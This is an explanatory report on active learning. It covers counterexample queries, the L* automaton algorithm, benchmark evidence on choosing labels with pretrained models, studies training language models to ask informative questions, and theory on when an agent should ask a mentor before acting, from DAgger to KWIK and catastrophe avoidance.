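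4. If the machine also shakes somewhere else, the teacher returns a speed from there, and the student moves up to rules with two ranges. If the teacher finds nothing, the student tightens its accuracy target and carries on until it reaches the error it wants.

For $k$ separate ranges, this takes at most about $k + \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ searches, or 13 for three ranges at an error of 0.001. The number of labels grows with the cube of $k$ but only with powers of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the student again saves labels by choosing its questions.

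A search can also deal with the confident errors that defeat other students. Suppose the student that considers only weight accepts a two-metre tube. A clerk who sees this can point out the mistake, and the tube proves that no rule based on weight alone will work. The student still needs to move to a richer class of rules that includes length.

The guarantee relies on the teacher finding a mistake whenever one exists, which is hard for a person to do. An editor who searches for an hour and finds no missed hate speech can't be sure there is none. Searching also tends to take more effort than labelling, so Beygelzimer and colleagues have the student ask for labels wherever those are enough. But they argue that the cases a search returns are likely to have correct labels, because the editor can choose an unmistakable example. With an ordinary label query, the editor has to judge whatever the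 student sends.

### Learning an automaton with L\*

Angluin's L\* algorithm combines two kinds of query in a similar way. It learns a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it finishes in a designated state. Fernando and colleagues give a two-state example that accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that end in 0. The student knows the two symbols but not the rule or the number of states.

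L\* keeps a table with a row for each way a string might begin and a column for each way it might continue. Two beginnings with identical rows look like the same state. At first the only column is "nothing added". The student asks about the empty string (no), 0 (yes) and 1 (no). Since the row for 0 differs from the row for the empty string, 0 must lead to a second state. To find out where that state leads, the student asks about 00 (yes) and 01 (no).

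| String so far | Accepted? | What the student concludes |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No | State A, where the machine starts |
| 0 | Yes | State B |
| 1 | No | Reading 1 in state A leads back to A |
| 00 | Yes | Reading 0 in state B stays in B |
| 01 | No | Reading 1 in state B leads to A |

Every row now matches A or B, so the student can draw the whole automaton and propose it. The teacher confirms it is right. The student used five membership queries and one equivalence query to learn a rule that covers infinitely many strings.

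Suppose instead that the rule accepts strings ending in 00. The first three answers are "no", so the student proposes a machine that rejects everything, and the teacher returns 00 as a counterexample. The student adds 00 and its beginnings to the rows. The empty string and 0 now have the same row, but adding a 0 to each gives different answers, so they can't be the same state. L\* separates them by adding a column for "followed by 0" and arrives at the correct three-state machine. It uses ten membership queries and two equivalence queries in total. The counterexample served the same purpose as the first shaking speed.

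Angluin proved that L\* always finds the smallest correct automaton, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. But very few teachers can confirm an entire rule. Her substitute was to check each proposal on random strings, and Fernando and colleagues give the number needed for the $i$-th proposal:

$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil.$$

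Checking the first proposal with an error of 0.001 and 95% confidence takes 3,689 random strings. The student that learned its rule with five questions would have to ask thousands more to check it. That isn't a problem if the teacher is a parser that answers in milliseconds, but a human teacher would spend nearly all of their time on checking.

### Pretrained models

Zhu notes that most guarantees for active learning assume simple classes of rules and few ambiguous cases. He showed that choosing can save exponentially many questions without the assumption about ambiguity, even for neural networks, but only if the student may decline to answer uncertain cases. For most practical problems, experiments are a better guide to the savings than these theorems.

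*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) studied tasks that the training examples leave ambiguous. If the examples include only red squares and blue circles, for instance, they don't show whether to sort a blue square by colour or by shape. Models pretrained on a large general dataset needed up to five times fewer labels when they queried the cases they were unsure about. Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing, or did worse.

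Tamkin and colleagues found that the pretrained models chose cases that settled the ambiguity, such as products from rare categories or objects against unusual backgrounds. These attributes were also much easier to separate in the models' internal representations. This plausibly explains their choices, since a student can't ask about blue squares if it has no notion of colour apart from shape. But "up to five times" is the best case, on tasks where a few unusual examples matter a lot.

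*Plex* (2022), a broader test of large pretrained models, found a smaller benefit. It compared random selection with the margin rule, which picks the cases where the student's top two answers are closest. With the margin rule, image models pretrained on the larger of two datasets needed roughly 30% fewer labels to match the best accuracy that random selection reached. Models pretrained on the smaller dataset needed roughly 20% fewer. Pretraining also improved the models' accuracy before they asked anything, so comparing a pretrained active student with a passive one without pretraining would greatly exaggerate the value of choosing.

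The model that chooses the queries probably also needs to be the one that learns from them. In *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), a pretrained network chose which images to label, but a different network, trained from scratch, learned from them. Pretraining the first network made the final results worse at most label budgets with one older selection method, and it didn't help with core-set selection. This doesn't contradict Tamkin and colleagues, because the second network lacked the pretraining that made the chosen images useful.

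How a language model is trained also affects how much labelled data active learning saves. In *On the Importance of Effectively Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Active Learning*, Margatina, Barrault and Aletras (2022) continued training a language model on all the unlabelled text for the task before using it to choose queries. This needed substantially less labelled data than standard fine-tuning, and they concluded that a poor training strategy could be "catastrophic" for active learning. A model that seems to choose bad questions may therefore sometimes be failing to learn from the answers.

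### How often choosing beats random selection

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, ran what they describe as the largest comparison so far. They took 92 labelled datasets, hid the labels, and simulated students that asked for them. They varied the selection method, batch size, model type, starting examples and train-test split. The roughly 4.6 million combinations took about 3.6 million hours of processor time.

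Of the 28 implementations tested, two selected at random and two used the true labels, which a real method wouldn't have, to show how well a chooser might do. Among the other 24, only the four implementations of the margin rule ranked above random selection overall. On most datasets, the differences between methods were below 1%. No method did well on every dataset, and several that ranked badly overall did very well on a few.

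Some of the earlier comparisons they cite look similar. Evans and colleagues (2013) found that random selection beat most active methods in 89% of their experiments, although they tried only a handful of datasets and two methods. Lu and colleagues (2023) re-ran a well-known benchmark and found that more than half the methods had no significant advantage over random selection.

A difference of one percentage point in accuracy can still mean a useful saving in labels. Suppose random selection reaches 89% accuracy with 500 labels and 90% with 1,000. A method that reaches 90% with 500 is only one point ahead at 500 labels, but it needs half as many labels to reach 90%. Learning curves flatten like this in most real problems, and Gonsior and colleagues note that most of the benefit of choosing comes in the early rounds. In the cut-off example, the advantage keeps growing as the student aims for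 higher accuracy. With real data, the model or the ambiguity of the cases usually limits accuracy, and random selection eventually reaches the same limit.

The ranking also puts slow methods at a slight disadvantage, because Gonsior and colleagues allowed five minutes per round and gave a score of zero to any combination that ran over or crashed. These were under 2% of combinations, concentrated in the largest datasets and one particularly slow method, so the rule probably doesn't explain why so many other methods did worse than random selection.

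Their explanation for the contradictions in earlier research is more convincing. When they drew small samples from their own results, the ranking of methods changed from sample to sample and became stable only with about 4,000 combinations. Five of the 17 earlier comparisons they list had fewer than 1,000. The software also mattered, since implementations of the same method from two different packages produced results with a correlation of only 44.5%.

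The grid used small datasets (at most 20,000 cases) and simple models with no pretraining, so it doesn't refute the results for pretrained models. Overall, the evidence suggests using the margin rule with a pretrained model and expecting to save perhaps a quarter of the labels, unless the task depends on rare cases.

This evidence is less informative about fine-tuning today's language models. The results from Margatina and colleagues date from 2022 and cover tasks where each answer is a category. When the teacher writes a full reply, each answer takes more work but gives the student more information, so the saving could be larger or smaller. Gonsior and colleagues cite a 2024 text classification study by Ghose and Nguyen in which no method consistently beat random selection across all the datasets.

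### Labels, money, computation and waiting time

The value of a saved label depends on who answers. Gonsior and colleagues put the 2021 price of accurately outlining the objects in one image at $6.40, so saving 30% of 10,000 such labels would save $19,200. A language model is a much cheaper teacher. *Robust Active Distillation* (Baykal, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) quotes six cents per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for answers from GPT-3, so a 100-token answer cost 0.6 cents. Saving 30% of 10,000 of those answers would save $18, which wouldn't pay for an engineer to set up the selection method. With a billion answers, a scale Baykal and colleagues have in mind, saving 30% would be worth $1.8 million.

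Choosing also uses computation that random selection doesn't. The student has to score the pool and retrain after every batch, and Baykal and colleagues follow the usual practice of retraining from scratch each time. For some methods, the computation grows with the square of the number of cases. The margin rule needs less than most, so the best method in the large comparison was also among the fastest. When the student is large and the teacher is a cheap model, the extra computation can easily cost more than the answers it saves.

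Waiting time can go up even when everything else goes down. In the surcharge example, each of the 12 questions depends on the previous answer. If every answer came from a laboratory test that took a day, the active student would need 12 days. A passive student could send off all 3,000 samples at once and have its rule the next day, if the laboratory had the capacity. Asking several questions per round is a good compromise:

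| Rounds of questions | Labels needed to place the cut-off among 3,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 108 |
| 3 | 41 |
| 4 | 26 |
| 12 | 12 |

With two rounds, the student spreads 54 questions evenly across the sorted cases, then another 54 across the gap where the answer changes. This avoids 96% of the labels, and each extra round saves less than the one before.

Large labelling projects rely on people working in parallel. Zhu describes how 48,940 online workers took more than two years to label ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million images. A student that asked one question at a time would have left almost all of them idle. Pauses between questions matter even with a single annotator. Gonsior and colleagues chose their five-minute limit because it is about the length of a coffee break.

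Simulated experiments leave out some labels that a real project needs, such as those for a random audit of the trained student. Testing beforehand whether choosing will help on a new dataset also takes extra labels, since a fair comparison requires labelling two sets of cases. And labels that suit one model may not suit its replacement, as happened with the image network that learned from another network's choices. A team that expects to change models may therefore get more long-term value from a random sample, even if that requires more labels now.

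## Can language models be trained to ask useful questions?

Training can make a small language model ask better questions, at least on tasks like the ones it trained on. It is harder to say how much the choice of questions helps the model learn, because a model that knows nothing about a subject improves with almost any relevant answers.

### Asking without training

In *INTERACT*, Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues (2025) had a student language model question a teacher model about a context that only the teacher could see. They collected 1,347 contexts: song lyrics, news articles, film plots, excerpts from academic papers, and images. They chose texts from after December 2023 so that the models would not already have read them. The student asked five open-ended questions and took a nine-question quiz after each answer, while still able to see the conversation so far. The students had no training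 in asking questions, only a prompt.

For comparison, some students first read a short lesson on the context, written by the larger model GPT-4o. These are the average quiz scores on the four kinds of text, in per cent:

| Student | No information | Five questions | Lesson only | Lesson, then five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 |
| LLaMA-8B | 38.1 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 72.4 |
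| LLaMA-70B | 60.3 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 82.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 59.7 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 46.8 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-9B | 47.2 | 63.7 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-27B | 52.8 | 65.2 | 77.8 | 79.6 |

Asking five questions raised the average score by 12 to 26 points. GPT-4o-mini's scores on the texts rose with each exchange, while its scores on images levelled off after the first couple.

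All seven students scored higher after reading the lesson than after asking five questions, by 3 to 13 points. Kendapadi and colleagues write in their abstract that students who start from nothing can, in as few as five turns, do as well as if they had read the lesson. That may be true for some kinds of material, but none of the averages above shows it. Five questions added only about two points for students who had already read the lesson.

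The students' scores before they ask anything are surprisingly high. GPT-4o-mini got 72% on the news quizzes without any information about the articles, even though Kendapadi and colleagues had tried to remove quiz questions that this same model could answer unaided. Background knowledge and lucky guesses probably account for much of this. As the teacher, with access to the text, GPT-4o-mini scored 90%. A fairer measure of each method may be how much of the gap between the uninformed student and the teacher it closed. Five questions closed about 61% of the gap, and the lesson closed about 73%.

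Most of these quizzes test facts, but *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied problems that require reasoning. The students were Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion. The student could ask five questions about a maths word problem or a short Python task, and the researchers instructed the teacher not to reveal the solution. The student made five attempts at the problem before its first question and another five after each reply. Each set of five counted as a success if any attempt was right.

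Without training, Qwen-7B solved 10% of the maths problems before asking anything, 29% after one question, 56% after two and 96% after five. Ambati and colleagues kept only problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually could not, so these aren't success rates on ordinary maths problems.

With a better prompt, a model can get some of the improvement after fewer questions. When Qwen-7B was prompted to work out what it knew and what it was missing before each question, its success rate after one question rose from 29% to 42%. After five questions, the prompt made no difference.

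*GuessingGame* (2025) found that prompting also helped in guessing games. Models often ran through a list of similar questions ("in New York?", "in Germany?"), and every model did much better when the prompt made it vary its questions and ask open-ended ones. Games with more information gain per question were shorter and more often ended in a correct guess, though some of that relationship could be because some targets are easier to guess.

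### Learning from the questions that worked

Ambati and colleagues went on to train their students, using the outcome of each question as the signal:

1. At some point in a conversation, a model proposes several candidate questions. This model is either the student itself or a stronger one with 30 billion parameters.
2. The teacher answers each candidate separately.
3. After each answer, the student makes five attempts at the problem. Its success is the candidate's score.
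4. The conversation continues from the best candidate and its answer, and the process repeats.
5. The student trains on the results. It first learns to imitate the winning questions. Direct preference optimisation then makes each winner more probable, and the losing candidates less probable, at that point in the conversation.

Expected information gain estimates a question's value before it is asked, using beliefs that may be wrong. This method instead measures the value afterwards, by asking the question and checking the student's attempts against the known solution. Once trained, the student has to predict which question would score best. The method doesn't need a list of hypotheses, so it suits questions in ordinary language, but it does need problems whose answers can be checked.

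It can also reward the wrong questions. Five attempts are a small sample, and Ambati and colleagues acknowledge that a question may look good by luck. The teacher also withholds only the final answer, so a question that gets it to explain every step but the last should score very well, even if the student hasn't identified any particular gap in its own understanding.

The largest gain Ambati and colleagues report is 54.7 percentage points, for Mistral-7B on maths. This table shows where it comes from:

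| Mistral-7B on maths | After 1 question | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training or feedback | 24.9% | 64.6% | 83.7% | 90.6% |
| Feedback first, no training | 48.9% | 74.9% | 86.6% | 90.5% |
| Feedback first, trained on its own questions | 69.4% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| Feedback first, trained on the stronger model's questions | 79.6% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 95.3% |

The 54.7 points are the difference between the top and bottom rows after one question, but by then the trained student had also received the teacher's feedback on two attempted solutions. It leads an untrained student with the same feedback by 30.7 points after one question and by 10.9 points on average over the conversation. For Qwen-7B, the average gain is 7.0 points with its own questions and 8.5 points with the stronger model's.

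The results for code are weaker. The largest gap is 22.9 points, again for Mistral-7B after one question. Training on the stronger model's questions improved Mistral-7B by an average of 7.2 points over untrained students that had the same prompts and feedback. Qwen-7B improved by 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

On maths, the benefit of training is mostly that students need fewer questions. The trained students reached the untrained students' final success rate about three questions sooner, but after five questions they were only slightly ahead. Ambati and colleagues also had the 72-billion-parameter model compare the questions that Qwen-7B asked before and after training. It rated the trained student's questions as similar to those the untrained student asked one to three turns later. This fits the other results, but the same model had also acted as the teacher.

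The questions a trained student saves must be weighed against those asked during training, when the teacher answers every candidate question, including the rejected ones. The smallest training set, for Qwen-7B on maths, contains 3,617 records, each of which required at least one teacher answer. A student that saves three questions per problem would have to work through about 1,200 problems to make up for those answers. This is not a problem if the teacher is a cheap model, but few human experts would answer several versions of every question so that a student could learn which was best.

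The test itself also raises some doubt, because the published algorithm evaluates the trained student on the same problems that supplied its training questions. If the experiments followed the algorithm exactly, some of the gain may come from the student having practised on those problems.

### Imitating a program that calculates information gain

For some puzzles, a program can work out the best question, and a language model can learn to ask good questions by imitating the program. Li and colleagues had a Bayesian program play a few thousand practice games, always asking the question with the highest expected information gain, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate it. They call this program the teacher, but it only demonstrates how to ask. In the sense used so far in this report, the teacher is the separate program that answers the questions.

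They used three puzzles:

- **Circuit Decoding.** This is the logic-circuit puzzle mentioned earlier. Each of the three circuits takes three binary inputs, which gives 24 possible outputs in all. The student can ask for 18 of them, one at a time, and then has to state all 24.
- **Movie Recommendation.** A simulated user gives hidden weights to eight attributes of a film. The student asks ten questions about which of two films the user prefers, then recommends one of 40 others.
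- **Word Guess.** The student has to find a secret word from a list of 40. After each guess it learns which letters are right and whether they are in the right place.

In Circuit Decoding, the list of available logic gates rules out most combinations of outputs. Between 252 and 3,924 remain, depending on the gates, so the student needs about 10.5 bits of information on average to identify the circuits. Each answer supplies at most one bit, so the Bayesian program's average of 11.0 questions is about as good as any questioner could do.

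| Puzzle | Measure | Before training | After training | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Decoding | All 24 outputs correct | 0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Movie Recommendation | Recommended the user's favourite | 3.2% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Word Guess | Average number of guesses | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The film result is better than it looks from the 34.5% alone, because the trained student's recommendation ranked about fifth out of 40 on average, compared with about twentieth before training. In Word Guess, the untrained model did worse than if it had read out the list in order, which takes 20.5 guesses on average. It presumably wasted many turns on repeated or invalid guesses.

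The trained student got 97% of individual circuits right, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is uneven because the student, a small model, had practised this exact puzzle thousands of times and the prompts were different.

Learning to copy the questions was sometimes not enough. One group of students learned only what to ask and what final answer to give. Another also learned to write down the program's beliefs before each step, such as its estimate of the user's weights or the words still possible. For circuits, the written beliefs made little difference (92.0% without them, 92.7% with them), because the answers to the questions already provide most of the solution. For films, they raised success from 8.5% to 34.5%, and in Word Guess they cut the average number of guesses from 19.2 to 3.4.

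The students without written beliefs had often asked good questions but failed to use the answers. Li and colleagues showed this for films by replacing one part of the process at a time. Giving the student the program's questions and answers barely helped. Keeping the student's questions but having a program work out the recommendation restored much of the lost success.

A larger language model, Llama-70B, was a poor substitute for the Bayesian program. It played badly, and students that imitated it learned to play badly too. They asked correctly formatted questions but never fully solved a circuit puzzle.

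### Does choosing the questions matter?

To test this directly, one could have the same teacher volunteer five hints, about as long as its answers, to a student that cannot ask questions. Neither Kendapadi and colleagues nor Ambati and colleagues ran this comparison. The written lesson in the first study comes closest, but a stronger model wrote it and its length wasn't matched to the five answers. In the second study, unrequested feedback on attempted solutions raised Qwen-7B's success after one question from 42% to 51%, but the student received this feedback only once, in addition to asking questions.

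Kendapadi and colleagues gave the transcript of a conversation between two LLaMA-70B models to LLaMA-8B, which had asked none of the questions. Averaged over the four kinds of text, LLaMA-8B scored about 62% with that transcript and about 61% with one from its own conversation. LLaMA-70B scored 75% with LLaMA-8B's transcript and 77% with its own.

LLaMA-8B went from 38% to 62% by reading answers to questions it hadn't asked, which is as much as it gained by asking its own. This seems inconsistent with their conclusion that passive exposure "cannot substitute for pro-active engagement". The experiment does show that the larger model's questions weren't much better than the smaller model's.

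Choosing one's own questions may still be useful in other settings. All the students here started with no knowledge of the text, so they had much the same gaps, and a question useful to one was probably useful to the others. Choosing should matter more when students know different things. For example, a doctor and a patient reading the same leaflet would want to ask different questions.

It is also hard to tell which questions helped. Kendapadi and colleagues measured 53 features of the conversations, such as the complexity of the language and how closely the questions matched the quiz, and trained a model to predict the student's improvement from them. For most kinds of material, the model could predict almost none of the improvement. It did best on song lyrics, where the features explained at most 14% of the variation.

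The teacher's knowledge may not even matter for maths. Ambati and colleagues repeated their experiment with smaller teachers, including one that was the same model as the student, and Qwen-7B improved by nearly the same amount each time. They suggest that the conversation itself helps the student to reason. This is plausible, because the test asks only for the final answer, and without an earlier conversation the student has no working to build on. The rise from 10% to 96% is therefore weak evidence of how much the student learned from its teacher. A useful control would let the student talk to itself for just as long.

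Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of questions matters. They trained some students to imitate a program that had the same kind of beliefs but asked random questions. Everything else stayed the same, including the number of questions allowed:

| Puzzle | Measure | Trained on random questions | Trained on information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Decoding | All 24 outputs correct | 50.0% | 92.0% |
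| Movie Recommendation | Recommended the user's favourite | 17.6% | 34.5% |
| Word Guess | Solved within three guesses | 71.2% | 91.7% |

The circuit students in this table did not write down their beliefs, while the others did. In Word Guess, the random-question students needed slightly fewer guesses on average than the students trained on information gain (3.1 compared with 3.4). In about 2% of games, the students trained on information gain accidentally dropped the secret word from their list of possible words, then repeated one wrong guess until they reached the limit of 40. A few such games can raise the average enough to cancel out the benefit of better questions in all the others.

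Other changes to the program had less predictable effects. On films, a version that used uncertainty sampling did slightly better than the one that used information gain, but its student succeeded only 19.4% of the time, compared with 34.5%, because the student kept repeating questions. For circuits, a version with exact beliefs asked slightly better questions than the usual program, which approximates them. Yet without written beliefs, its student solved only 64% of the puzzles, compared with 92% for the usual student. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact version's question sequences were harder to predict and so harder to copy.

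Some of these differences could be noise, since each student comes from a single training run. Two of the Word Guess students happened to have identical training data, but without written beliefs they averaged 19.2 and 15.4 guesses. The advantage over random questions is more convincing because it is large and appears in all three puzzles.

### Weaker teachers

Kendapadi and colleagues found that a weaker teacher did little harm. A LLaMA-70B student taught by LLaMA-8B scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on academic papers and film plots than one taught by LLaMA-70B, and 0.5 to 1.4 points lower on news and lyrics. A LLaMA-8B student gained just as little from having the larger teacher.

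However, the weaker teacher still had the full text. It was worse at reading and explaining, but it knew things the student didn't and could look up the answers to most questions. These students had also read a lesson before they began. Questions add only about two points after a lesson, so even a teacher that failed to help would have made little difference.

Asking questions made up for a poor lesson. LLaMA-8B scored 71% after a lesson by GPT-4o and 65% after one by a model of its own size. When it also asked five questions, it scored about 72% in both cases.

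Teacher quality mattered much more for code. Teachers with 32 and 72 billion parameters raised Qwen-7B's success rate by about 30 and 40 points, while teachers with 7 and 14 billion lowered it. Ambati and colleagues suggest that the smaller teachers could solve the tasks but explained them badly and misled the student. That may be true of the 14-billion-parameter teacher, because the researchers chose problems it could solve. They didn't do this for the 7-billion-parameter teacher, which was the same model as the student and so probably could not solve many of the problems.

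The student needs help with every problem and always gets five questions, so it also never has to decide whether to ask. A student that asked for help with everything would do very well on this test, even though people would find it exhausting to work with.

### What the student keeps

In all three studies, the answers a student receives exist only in the text of the conversation. In earlier examples of active learning, such as Lewis and Gale's news classifier, the student retrained on the answers and could use them on every later case. In the study by Kendapadi and colleagues, a student that learns a film's plot by asking about it loses that knowledge when the conversation ends. They leave long-term retention as an open question, and Ambati and colleagues say their method does not address it.

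One could test whether the student retains what it learned by deleting the conversation and giving it the same quiz or a similar maths problem. Without further training, its quiz score should fall back to where it began. The maths result is harder to predict, because a student that had learned a general method might keep some of it, but only if its parameters had changed. In these experiments, only the training in how to ask changes the parameters, and its effects last after the conversation is deleted.

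The lasting effect of training may be quite specific. Li and colleagues trained students on two of their three puzzles and tested them on the third, in all three combinations. Each student could solve the two puzzles it had practised. On the third, any improvement over the untrained model was small enough to be noise, and in one combination there were signs that training had made the student worse. The students had learned a procedure for each puzzle but no general habit of looking for the most informative question.

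This limits the method's usefulness. To create the training games, Li and colleagues need a full list of hypotheses and a model of how the answers depend on them. Where those exist, the Bayesian program can ask the questions itself, and it asks better ones than the student. A language model would be more useful where nobody can write down the hypotheses, but the skill would have to transfer to those cases.

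Transfer may still be possible with different training. Li and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions and found that the improvement carried over to new recommendation and shopping tasks, but those models did not have to choose what to ask. The students in the transfer test had also practised only two of the three puzzles, which is very few to learn a general skill from.

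## When should an agent ask before it acts?

An agent should ask before it acts when a wrong action could do harm it can't undo and it has no good reason to think its own choice is safe. Researchers have proved that, under strong assumptions, an agent following this kind of rule can become almost as safe as its teacher while asking less and less often. In a complicated world, though, it may have to ask before most actions for a very long time.

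When an agent acts on a guess, it changes the environment it has to work in, whereas a classifier's wrong guess during training does no harm. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which is about agents built from language models, lists deleting records, sending messages and making payments as actions that are hard to reverse. An agent that makes an unchecked assumption at the second step of a task may also base every later step on it.

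### Why copying the teacher isn't enough

Suppose a student learns to steer by watching a good driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so almost all the examples come from there. Sooner or later the student steers slightly wrong and ends up near the verge, where it has few examples to copy. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the examples it has seen.

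Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how these errors compound. If the student errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations its teacher meets, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes when it acts on its own for $T$ steps. For example, if the student has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step and does everything wrong from then on, it takes an average of 4.9 wrong actions over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if it could recover from each mistake immediately. Over 200 steps the average is about 19, nearly four times as many.

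Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the teacher's answers in the places the student actually reaches:

1. The teacher drives, and the student trains to imitate it.
2. The student drives, and the teacher says what it would have done in each situation that came up.
3. The student adds these answers to all the earlier ones and retrains on the whole collection.
4. The last two steps repeat, and the version that does best on a separate test is kept.

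The student can also share control with the teacher in the early rounds, but Ross and colleagues found that the simple version above often worked best. DAgger beat earlier methods in a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

The guarantee depends on whether mistakes can be put right. Let $J$ be the total cost of a journey, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to it if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. After enough rounds, one of the student's policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

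$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy and $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy open to the student could have had in the situations it visited. If the teacher can steer back from the verge in a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the student has driven off a cliff, even an excellent teacher can't help. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than for plain imitation.

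DAgger also needs a lot of answers because it asks about every step of every journey. Fifty journeys of 1,000 steps each would take 50,000 answers. The student still carries out its own bad choices while it collects the answers, which is fine in a game but not on a public road.

Later variants address both problems by having the student hand over control before it acts. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict whether the student's next action will differ greatly from the teacher's. If so, the teacher takes over, and the student trains on those situations. ThriftyDAgger hands over when a committee of models disagrees about the action, or when the estimated chance of finishing the task gets too low, and it adjusts both thresholds to fit a budget. Checking for both makes sense because a familiar situation, such as crossing a narrow bridge, can still be dangerous. But all these triggers are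 predictions, and a student that doesn't recognise a dangerous moment won't ask for help, as with the beginner in the Pac-Man experiment.

### Saying "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a much stricter standard, known as KWIK. Cases arrive one at a time, possibly in the order that makes learning hardest. For each case, the student must either give an answer within $\varepsilon$ of the truth or say "I don't know" and then see the answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of failure must be at most $\delta$. The student may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, since otherwise it could succeed by never answering.

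One of their examples is a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he or she is present, unless a second regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who is who. With three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible pairs. Suppose that Ann starts the fights and Bob stops them:

| Night | In the bar | Pairs still possible | Pairs that predict a fight | Student's answer | What happens |
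|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cal | 6 | 2 | I don't know | No fight |
| 2 | Bob, Cal | 4 | 1 | I don't know | No fight |
| 3 | Ann, Bob, Cal | 3 | 0 | No fight | No fight |
| 4 | Bob | 3 | 1 | I don't know | No fight |
| 5 | Ann, Bob | 2 | 1 | I don't know | No fight |
| 6 | Ann, Cal | 1 | 1 | Fight | Fight |

The student answers only when all the remaining pairs agree. On night 6 it correctly predicts a fight without ever having seen one. Each time the student says "I don't know", that night's outcome rules out at least one pair, so a student with $N$ hypotheses says it at most $N-1$ times. This order of nights is the worst possible for three regulars. If the student could choose who came to the bar, three nights would always be enough.

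A student that refuses to guess may have to admit ignorance many times. With the earlier rule that accepts only one secret string, a student that always guesses "no" until it is corrected makes one mistake. But *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out that a KWIK student may have to see every possible string but one before it is sure. Noise also increases the number of admissions. The bound allows 185 for a student estimating a biased coin's probability of heads to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the student could observe the probability directly, it would need only one.

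But guessing can also keep an agent ignorant. In another example from Li, Littman and Walsh, an agent chooses between three routes whose true costs are 12, 13 and 15. It tries the route that costs 13 and, from what it sees there, makes a plausible estimate that the other two cost 14 each. It then takes the same route forever, because nothing on it contradicts the estimate. A KWIK student would notice that it can't work out the cost of the best route from the costs it has seen, and would try that route.

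It is reasonable for a student to try an unknown route if the worst outcome is a slow journey, but it needs to ask first if the route might be fatal. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the extreme case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and abstaining a finite one. When both penalties are finite, the student can accept some risk of being wrong. If a question costs £2 of the teacher's time and a mistake costs £200, the student should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, leaving aside what the answer would teach it.

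### Avoiding catastrophe with a teacher's help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a student for which some mistakes are irreparable. At each step $t$ the student sees a situation $x_t$, then either acts or asks. If it asks, the teacher (they say "mentor") shows what it would do, and the student does that. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance that action $y_t$ avoids a catastrophe at that step, assuming there has been none so far. The student never observes these chances, since in real life one sees only whether disaster struck. Its regret is the teacher's overall chance of survival minus its own:

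$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the teacher's policy.

Plaut and colleagues require the student's total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step approach zero, which is far too weak here. A student that is 99.9% safe at each step looks good on average, but it has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues also want the share of steps on which the student asks to approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

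The student needs some way to apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

If the student does in situation $x$ what the teacher did in a similar situation $x'$, the chance of avoiding disaster changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

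Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues report in the version published in 2025 that, in general, a student either keeps asking on some fixed share of all steps or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the teacher is perfectly safe and the student knows every situation in advance.

The proof uses a world with many small, unrelated details. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the proof divides that range into 20,000 equal sections. A separate coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent in any other. The risk of the wrong action rises gradually from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 40,000 in the middle.

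If a student takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, at least 19,000 sections never get a question. The student therefore guesses on about 950,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 80,000, so after 475,000 wrong guesses the student has about a 0.3% chance of survival, while the teacher is certain to survive.

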